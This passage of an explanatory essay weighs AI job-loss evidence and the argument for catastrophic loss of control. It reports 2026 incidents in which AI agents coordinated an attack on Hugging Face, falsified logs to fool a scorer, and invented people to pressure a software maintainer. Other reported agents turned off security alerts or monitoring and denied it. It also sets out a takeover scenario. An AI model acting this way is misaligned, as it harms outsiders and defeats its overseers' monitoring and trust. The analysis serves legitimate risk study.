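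These are announcements rather than layoffs. A company may take years to carry out a plan, rely partly on people leaving voluntarily, or change its mind. The figures are also small compared with ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in a typical month, whereas the announced cuts attributed to AI in 2026 averaged about 13,000 a month.

An announced cut can also be "due to AI" without any displacement. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told CBS News (2026) that whether or not AI is replacing the individual jobs, it is taking the money for them. If a technology company dismisses 500 recruiters to pay for data centres, it has cut jobs because of AI, but AI is not doing the recruiters' work.

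Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who hired too many people during the pandemic, or whose products are selling badly, can present the resulting layoffs as preparation for the future. Investors are likely to prefer that explanation. Critics call the practice "AI washing". Outsiders cannot easily estimate how common it is, because they rarely learn what a company would have done without AI.

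The sudden changes in the count suggest that it depends on a few large announcements, since AI can't have become 16 times better at replacing people between October and November. The types of company citing AI are also changing. Consumer goods makers and insurers attributed cuts to it in November, and Challenger said that they were tying it to long-term plans for organising work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This could mean that AI is displacing workers beyond the technology industry, or just that more companies outside the industry are using AI to explain their cuts.

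The Challenger count can also be too low. An insurer that stops replacing clerks who leave makes no announcement, and another firm may describe automation as "restructuring". Since the payroll evidence points to reduced hiring, the Challenger figures probably miss the main way AI affects young workers, if it does affect them. Because the figures record what employers say about AI, they cannot measure how many jobs it has taken.

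Announced job cuts for all reasons were 41 per cent lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period a year before. But The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) describes a labour market with few openings as well as few layoffs, which is particularly hard on people looking for their first job.

### Forecasts

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace roughly 9 per cent of American workers over a decade. With about 160 million people in work, that is some 14 million, or 120,000 a month. That monthly figure is about nine times the monthly rate of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026, but only about 7 per cent of ordinary monthly layoffs.

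How harmful this would be depends on how quickly the displaced workers found other jobs. If each spent six months out of work, around 700,000 would be unemployed at any one time, raising the unemployment rate by about 0.4 percentage points. If each spent two years out of work, the rate would rise by about 1.7 points. The employment data collected so far cannot confirm the forecast, because it depends on how widely firms will adopt AI in the 2030s.

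In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. The American unemployment rate was 4.1 per cent in October 2026. His forecast runs until 2030 and could still prove right, but the first year and a half gives it little support.

Extending the trend in the payroll data does not produce his figure either. The gap among young workers grew by about 4 percentage points in eleven months. At that rate, it would reach about 35 per cent in mid-2030. That would be very serious for the people affected, but it is less than half. The gap also compares young workers in exposed occupations with other young workers, rather than counting jobs eliminated.

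Job losses would have to accelerate to reach Amodei's figure. He has reason to expect this because AI is improving quickly. Frank and colleagues note that the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every three months since 2024. But the hiring gap has grown far more slowly than that. A firm has to rearrange work around AI, check its output and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and better models do not automatically speed this up. Amodei's forecast relies on extrapolating from what AI can do and on an assumption about how soon employers will act on it.

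The German managers surveyed by Rost and Stephany expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers over the next two years, and their hiring of beginners even more. However, Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity and new kinds of work instead.

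The decline in junior hiring might reverse. In every version of Catrinescu's model where the number of juniors a firm needs reaches a low point, it does so in 2027. After that, AI lets juniors do more of the work that only senior staff could do before, at about a third of the cost, and their share of the workforce rises from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035. These projections rest on assumed rates of adoption and learning that nobody has measured, so they are useful mainly as a warning against expecting the trend of the last three years to continue.

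In July 2026 a group of economists published a statement, "We Must Act Now". Acemoglu signed it, although he had estimated in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, that AI would raise the economy's productivity by less than 0.7 per cent over ten years. A signature on such a statement is therefore poor evidence that the signatory expects mass unemployment.

Acemoglu's earlier work suggests why someone who expects modest gains might still want governments to act. In the task model, workers are worse off when AI takes over many of their tasks but raises productivity only slightly, because output does not grow enough to make up for the loss. Acemoglu has argued for years that technology companies put too much effort into replacing people and too little into giving them new tasks, and that governments can influence this choice. On that view, governments don't need to predict the unemployment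 rate in 2035 before acting, and waiting has a downside because firms are already deciding what to build and whom to train.

The same is true of the young people in the payroll data, whatever is causing their difficulties. Lambert and Schindler point out that people learn much of their trade in their first jobs, and that those who start work in a bad market can suffer for years. If employers keep hiring too few beginners, they will also have fewer experienced workers later. Today's graduates may be well past the age when firms hire trainees by the time economists agree on whether AI or remote work caused the problem.

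## Loss of control: the argument and the evidence

There has never been a permanent loss of control over AI, so there are no cases to count, whereas economists who disagree about young workers can count jobs. The case for worrying about loss of control consists of an argument with several steps and, since the summer of 2026, a series of incidents in which AI agents showed small-scale versions of the predicted behavior.

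### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues count AI systems acting outside anyone's control as loss of control only if regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". An escaped agent that engineers shut down after a week of harm would not qualify, but it might if copies of it were running on thousands of machines in countries that refused to help.

Misuse does not count as loss of control, because the person misusing the system is in full control of it. An ordinary malfunction does not count either, because the system does nothing to prevent people from fixing it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions. Such an answer could kill a patient, but the operator can still correct the model or switch it off.

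Misuse can lead to loss of control. Someone might tell a system to escape, out of malice or in the belief that AI deserves freedom, and then be unable to stop it themselves. Bengio and colleagues separately consider the possibility that people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system resisting them.

Other people use the phrase more loosely. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported "loss-of-control incidents" a day in the 30 days to 7 August. Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. By the stricter definition,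 no loss of control has happened, because people regained control each time. Some of the disagreement about whether this risk is real is about which events the phrase covers.

### The five premises

The argument for a catastrophic loss of control has five premises:

1. People will build AI systems that plan better than people do.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals.
3. The goals will be hard to specify and check, so some systems will pursue goals that nobody intended.
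4. Resources, influence and continued operation are useful for most goals, so these systems will seek them at people's expense.
5. People will fail to correct the systems in time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one of the best-known versions of the argument, in which all of this might happen by 2070. His version also includes a premise about incentives to build such systems and another that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds that the argument's defenders have not established a strong enough form of the premise about resources and influence.

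### Planning and goals

AI companies are openly trying to build systems that plan better than people, and the tasks their agents can complete have been getting longer for years. Some writers still doubt that anyone can build a system capable of disempowering humanity by 2070. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as normal technology*. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. A system with a brilliant plan still needs money, machines or people to carry it out, and people can refuse to provide them. On this view, people will also have AI tools of their own, which will make them much harder to outdo than people without such tools.

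In this argument, a system pursues a goal if it keeps choosing actions that bring some outcome closer and tries another way when something blocks it. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense without wanting anything. Companies build agents that pursue goals because customers will pay more for a repaired program than for advice on repairing it.

But many versions of the argument make the stronger assumption that the system does everything in service of its goals, like the perfectly rational consumer in an economics textbook. Thorstad notes that this may not describe AI agents well. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may have a jumble of tendencies that never add up to a plan lasting years. However, companies are working to make agents pursue goals more consistently, because customers want agents that finish long jobs. OpenAI calls one of the models involved in the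 July 2026 attack on Hugging Face "highly persistent".

### Goals that nobody intended

The racing game whose developers rewarded points instead of winning is an example of goal misspecification. Thorstad describes another, in which researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to the coin and going to that location had earned the same rewards in training, so the developers could not have told from the agent's scores which goal it had learned.

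Relatedly, a system's goals are hard to check because developers mostly judge it by its outputs, and it can learn to produce outputs that look good. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at finding correct answers.

Thorstad accepts that developers will often get goals slightly wrong. A system that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that either treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it is or values something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He does not think the experiments show misalignment of this kind, since many of them used very simple systems with a single number to maximise.

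Thorstad takes an example from Russell, in which a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person to run trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of text what people want and what horrifies them, so they are less likely to take an instruction this literally.

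That is good evidence that the model can recognise an atrocity when someone describes one, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do hours into a difficult task. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and then joined it. Still, no known failure comes close to the degree of misalignment that Thorstad says the argument requires.

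### Instrumental convergence

A system that cures diseases and a system that plays chess have different goals, but both do better with more computing power, and neither can achieve its goal if it is switched off. In 2012 Nick Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

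Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks the argument needs the last claim, and that it does not follow from the others. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful but be unwilling to take it from everyone else.

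In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically. They define the power of a position, roughly, as the reward per step that the best plan from there could collect, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. As a simplified example of their result, suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and then settle in room A or room B. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order.

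The three rewards can be ordered in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. The power of being off is 2, the average of the three rewards. The power of staying on is about 2.67, because the agent can choose the better room. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, staying on would be better in 99 per cent of cases. This holds even if the agent has no fear of death, because being off is only one of many outcomes.

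Thorstad has two main objections to using this result to predict what AI systems will do. The first is that counting possible rewards does not show how likely each one is. Someone could in principle value robbing an old lady more than helping her across the street, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Decent people are still not decent by luck, because upbringing does not instill values at random, and neither does AI training.

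In his second objection, he imagines that developers replace the "off" outcome with a place the agent can never leave, containing a huge number of harmless states in which it counts sheep. By the same mathematics, most sets of rewards would favour going there. If real agents went there, developers would have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they did not, because the sheep-counting states are all much the same, the number of states would be a poor guide to how agents behave when someone tries to switch them off.

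Both objections are strong if the theorem is treated as a forecast. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that avoiding shutdown would extend to taking resources from others. But the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on the theorem. Carlsmith's premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power, which could be true even if most possible systems would not. Companies also want agents to finish tasks, so they choose goals that an agent is more likely to achieve if it keeps running. Defenders of the argument still have to explain why such a system would go as far as disempowering humanity, and Thorstad's demand for more evidence on this point is fair.

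### Correcting a system in time

People often correct dangerous machines, so the last premise needs a reason why AI would be different. One is that a misaligned system might hide its misalignment, since people would intervene if they discovered it. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models during training for trying to evade oversight can produce models that evade the monitoring instead. They also warn that competing companies may cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow them down.

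Narayanan and Kapoor reply that giving a system the right goals is only one way to control it. Engineers also limit what a machine can reach, monitor it, audit it and install devices that cut it off when something goes wrong. They also argue that a company would not normally give an important job to a system that had not proved reliable in smaller ones, where its faults would show. Bengio and colleagues agree that the setting matters. They say the harm an AI system could do depends on the importance of what it is connected to, the channels it can act through and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that can rent computers has more opportunities to cause harm than a customer service chatbot.

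An AI system's good record on small tasks is reassuring only if the system behaves the same way on large ones. That assumption is less safe for a model that can sometimes detect when it is being tested than for a bridge or a turbine. Limits on access are a more reliable safeguard because they do not depend on the system's good behaviour, provided that the company has set them up properly.

### How the premises multiply

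For the argument to succeed, all five premises must be true. Anyone can estimate the chance of this by multiplying five probabilities, provided that each one assumes the earlier premises are true:

chance of all five = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

Someone who gives each of the five premises a probability of 80 per cent gets 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, for the conclusion, while someone who gives each 50 per cent gets about 3 per cent. The two might describe their views of any single premise in similar terms, as "probable" and "could go either way", yet their conclusions differ by a factor of ten.

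Carlsmith states each of his premises on the assumption that the previous ones are true, and this makes a large difference to the probabilities people assign. A person asked whether engineers will fail to correct a faulty AI system may think of today's chatbots and answer 5 per cent. The same person might answer 50 per cent if asked about the relevant case, a system that already plans better than the engineers do and already seeks influence at their expense.

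The method can mislead in other ways. Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result even when the risk is unchanged. Ten premises at 80 per cent each give only 11 per cent. The product also covers only one route to disaster, and there may be others. The calculation is useful mainly for finding the premise that two people disagree about most.

### The evidence up to February 2026

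In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control. At the time, AI agents still lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, which an escaped system would probably need.

In the laboratory studies where models disabled simulated oversight, researchers had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. But the models typically failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. An instruction to succeed at all costs also invites extreme behaviour, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether agents would act this way if nobody had suggested it.

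### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents then discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

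The agents divided up the work. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received a task that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers to their tests, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Journalists first reported that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, corrected its reporting after the investigation, but Hindustan Times was still giving the old version in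 November.

They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, the recorded command differs from the one that ran. These cases were small in scale and aimed at the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as air crash investigators. But the main findings do not depend on fine detail,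 and OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges. In ten of these attempts, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

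Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

None of these agents escaped. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had also not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible unless it went beyond the intended scope. But AISI found that this did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. It is also unclear when, if ever, the agents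 reasoned about the people they were deceiving as real rather than as part of the test.

Security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The phrase recalls the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have wanted.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models had internet access by mistake during security tests, Hindustan Times reports. One model mistook a real business for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the business's user data and deleted records. Another compromised accounts unrelated to its task, then stopped. According to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a Gemini model broke into three companies in May after a similar mistake, and an Anthropic model sent the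 Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder in July.

Some accounts are disputed. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had reached RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers. Independent researchers say the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI calls what they did "benign".

Two cases at OpenAI in October are especially informative because they happened during internal programming work rather than security tests. The company had told an agent not to send messages on a workplace app, and the agent treated this as permission to turn off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed a tool that monitored its activity while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation and was trying to establish whether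 the models had been overzealous or had some tendency to avoid oversight, according to the Lithuanian report *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* on tv3.lt.

### A warning of takeover, or learned cheating

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra treats the July attack as a major warning. Six months earlier, the typical incident of this kind was a single agent altering a test so that it would pass. Compared with those cases, she writes, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her personal judgement of how serious the incident was, not an estimate of the probability of a takeover.

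Cotra fears that a takeover would begin inside an AI company. In her scenario, agents first keep a hidden operation running on the company's own computers. They then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems that might detect them. Meanwhile, the company gives these models more and more of its work, until the agents control how it builds its next models. By then, governments and armies may depend on them too. In August she thought leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps are much less certain, and she calls the whole sequence plausible rather than likely.

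Breakthrough Journal, an American magazine on technology and the environment, published the opposite interpretation. Its two writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say that training rewarded cheating that went undetected, so the models learned to cheat and to cover it up. In their account, OpenAI then turned off its usual commercial safeguards and gave the models impossible tasks, vast computing budgets and a badly secured test environment. The writers compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something breaks. They say they have no special expertise in AI, but their explanation does not conflict with the investigators' findings.

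They also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but if misalignment means a mismatch with what developers or users intend, the idea is coherent as long as one specifies whose intentions are meant. A model that helps its user make a bioweapon may do what the user intends while violating the developer's intentions. They are less convincing when they claim that every high-profile incident took place in a setting designed to test a model's limits, since the agents that interfered with OpenAI's monitoring in October were doing programming work.

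The two readings have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Cotra's argument does not require the agents to have a will. One of her readers suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. This is instrumental convergence, and it does not require an inner life. According to the argument, cheating learned in training is also one way systems come to pursue goals nobody intended. Whether the agents "wanted" to take a hacked company's data makes little difference to the harm.

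The readings differ on whether the behaviour would grow into something people could not stop. OpenAI can fix the problem if it comes from a few faults in training and security, but it may return in each new model if it comes from rewarding agents for success on ever longer tasks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the planned remedies would address its causes, and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. The answers would do more to resolve the disagreement than a debate about consciousness.

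### What the incidents show about each premise

The incidents do not show that AI systems plan better than people. A volunteer saw through the fake identities in the British case. The July agents needed large numbers and several days, and they attacked Hugging Face to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. But they kept complicated projects going after individual agents had stopped, which fits poorly with the February description of agents losing track of long tasks. The conclusion that no system could sustain a takeover may still be right, but systems now seem closer to being able to.

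The premise that systems will pursue goals has much stronger support. Agents given impossible tasks kept looking for other routes, and the British agents carried on after their first attempts failed. The incidents also support the premise about unintended goals. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but hundreds of its agents worked on deceiving the scorer instead. However, a high score on a test is a narrow, short-lived goal, far from the extreme misalignment that Thorstad describes.

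The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. Without being told to, the agents sought information, allies and influence over the people or programs judging them, all of which were useful even for a goal as modest as passing a test. But several July agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, so they did not put their continued operation above everything else. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, which supports Thorstad's view that learned scruples can outweigh a useful goal, although about 700 others took part.

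People did correct the agents, though more slowly than the test designers had planned. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to failure, and that success depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The agents also made little effort to hide from people, although they did try to hide from the scorer. The incidents therefore show that companies can fail to prevent an attack, but they provide little evidence about whether people could stop agents that tried hard to stay hidden.

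Someone who gave all five premises 50 per cent before the summer might now give 90 per cent to the two about systems pursuing goals and acquiring unintended ones. The combined probability would rise from about 3 per cent to about 10 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt would be about how capable the systems become, how far they would go to gain influence, and whether people could stop them.

### Whether "speculative" still fits

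Until 2026, the claim that AI agents will act against their developers' intentions, deceive people and attack outsiders without instructions was largely an argument supported by laboratory studies. There are now victims of such behavior. The claim that such agents will permanently take control from humanity is still speculative, because nobody has observed a system that sought lasting power for itself or that people were unable to stop.

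Narayanan and Kapoor's test for a speculative risk is whether further research could settle it, and results like the summer's events should change opinion, in either direction. If OpenAI removes the rewards for cheating and its next models stop interfering with their monitoring, the Breakthrough Journal's explanation will look much more plausible. The agents that interfered in October ran on newer models than those identified by name in the July attack. By November the company had reported another case, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that training meant to make its models safer had caused this.

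## Weighing severity against probability

Someone can think a permanent loss of control over AI is unlikely and still rank it above autonomous weapons and job loss. The usual argument for this uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as saving 100 people for certain.

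### The expected-value argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Human extinction would be vastly worse than the other harms AI might cause.
2. The chance that AI causes it, mainly through misaligned systems that people fail to correct, is not negligible.
3. People can lower that chance by working on it.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. A weapons programme has a 90 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives, so it saves 9,000 in expectation. A research programme lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. With 8.2 billion people alive, it saves 820,000 lives in expectation (8.2 billion × 0.0001), about 91 times as many. The two programmes would be equally good if the research lowered the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points.

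These figures exclude people not yet born, and they don't show how likely each programme is to work. The weapons programme will very probably save people, while the research has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting whether humanity survives.

The calculation depends on how much a programme would reduce the risk of extinction, though most public argument is about the total risk. Suppose Ana puts the total risk at 10 per cent and thinks the research would remove a millionth of it. She should expect the research to save 820 lives, and should prefer the weapons programme. If Ben puts the risk at only 0.1 per cent but thinks the research would remove a hundredth of it, he should expect it to save 82,000 lives, 100 times Ana's figure.

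The research could also backfire, for instance by making AI agents seem safe enough for companies to give them more power. If it had a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved would fall from 820,000 to 164,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. More research might therefore be wasted, or the most useful work might still be to be done.

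Comparing extinction with job loss requires putting a monetary value on lives. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, 820,000 lives are worth $8.2 trillion, or about 26 per cent of a year's American output. To match that, a jobs programme would have to prevent a loss about as large, relative to the economy, as the fall in output between 1929 and 1933. Using the American figure favours the research programme, because most of the world's people are poorer than Americans and governments usually put a lower price on their lives. The comparison also leaves out the effects of unemployment on people other than lost income.

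### A low bar for attention

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the more modest rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments, for example, treat many patients as possible heart attack cases, although most turn out not to have had one, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

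Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 with seven people on board. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, where the whole species is at stake, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, anyone who dismisses the danger would have to be extremely confident that it is not real.

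This is a good argument against ignoring loss of control, but it does not show that this risk should come first. Many other dangers also meet such a low standard, including a drone swarm attack on a city.

### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than America's annual output per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 per cent of output, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

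These sums are what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model of how well spending works. In his main case:

- the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent;
- at most half of that risk is removable;
- spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part.

On these assumptions, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of its output on reducing the risk every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, and was zero in about a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports his conclusion as at least 1 per cent of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

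However, the 15.8 per cent looks too high on Jones's own assumptions. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost each person about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The equations appear to compare one year's cost with ten years' benefit. The simulations use the same equations, so their average is probably too high as well.

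Whether it is worth spending a year's output to reduce the risk depends on how large the risk is. The spending would cost $85,000 per person and, on Jones's assumptions, remove a quarter of the total risk. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person if the total risk is 1 per cent, which is less than the spending costs, but $125,000 if the risk is 5 per cent, which is more. Jones may still be right that society spends far too little, since the first few billion dollars could reduce the risk by much more per dollar than he assumes.

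Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even if the risk is around 1 per cent, it would be worth giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. But this figure assumes the risk would be removed completely, and nobody knows how to do that.

### The probabilities people give

The table below gives some of the best-known estimates. Those of Hubinger, Musk and Amodei appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Hinton's comes from a BBC interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The figures for AI researchers and a Harvard audience are from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The others come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants included superforecasters,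 people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Next decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Elon Musk | AI destroys humanity | None given | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
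| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | Median about 50% |

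These estimates cover different outcomes. Amodei's outcome could be terrible without killing everyone, and the researchers' figure includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Other warnings include no probability. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Axios also quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, but that forecast doesn't include how likely they are to do so.

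Like Hubinger's, the other individual figures are personal judgements. Hinton said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Axios explains that inside an AI company, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Multiplying 10 per cent by the world's population of 8.2 billion gives 820 million expected deaths, which sounds much more precise than the judgement behind it.

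The researchers' figure comes from a larger survey. Its organisers invited about 20,000 AI researchers, and 2,778 responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe in the danger. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underrate its method because of misunderstandings. The organisers worded the question about extinction in several ways, and the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the version. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

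It is hard to know how closely those who answered resemble those who did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The choice of respondents can make a large difference. The median answer from the Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, was ten times that of the researchers, though the question and the answer format also differed slightly.

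Newer surveys have not produced a decisive figure. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 per cent found it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Someone can call an event plausible while giving it a 2 per cent chance, so these answers can't go into an expected-value calculation. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels in spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. It concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

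### Numbers without a track record

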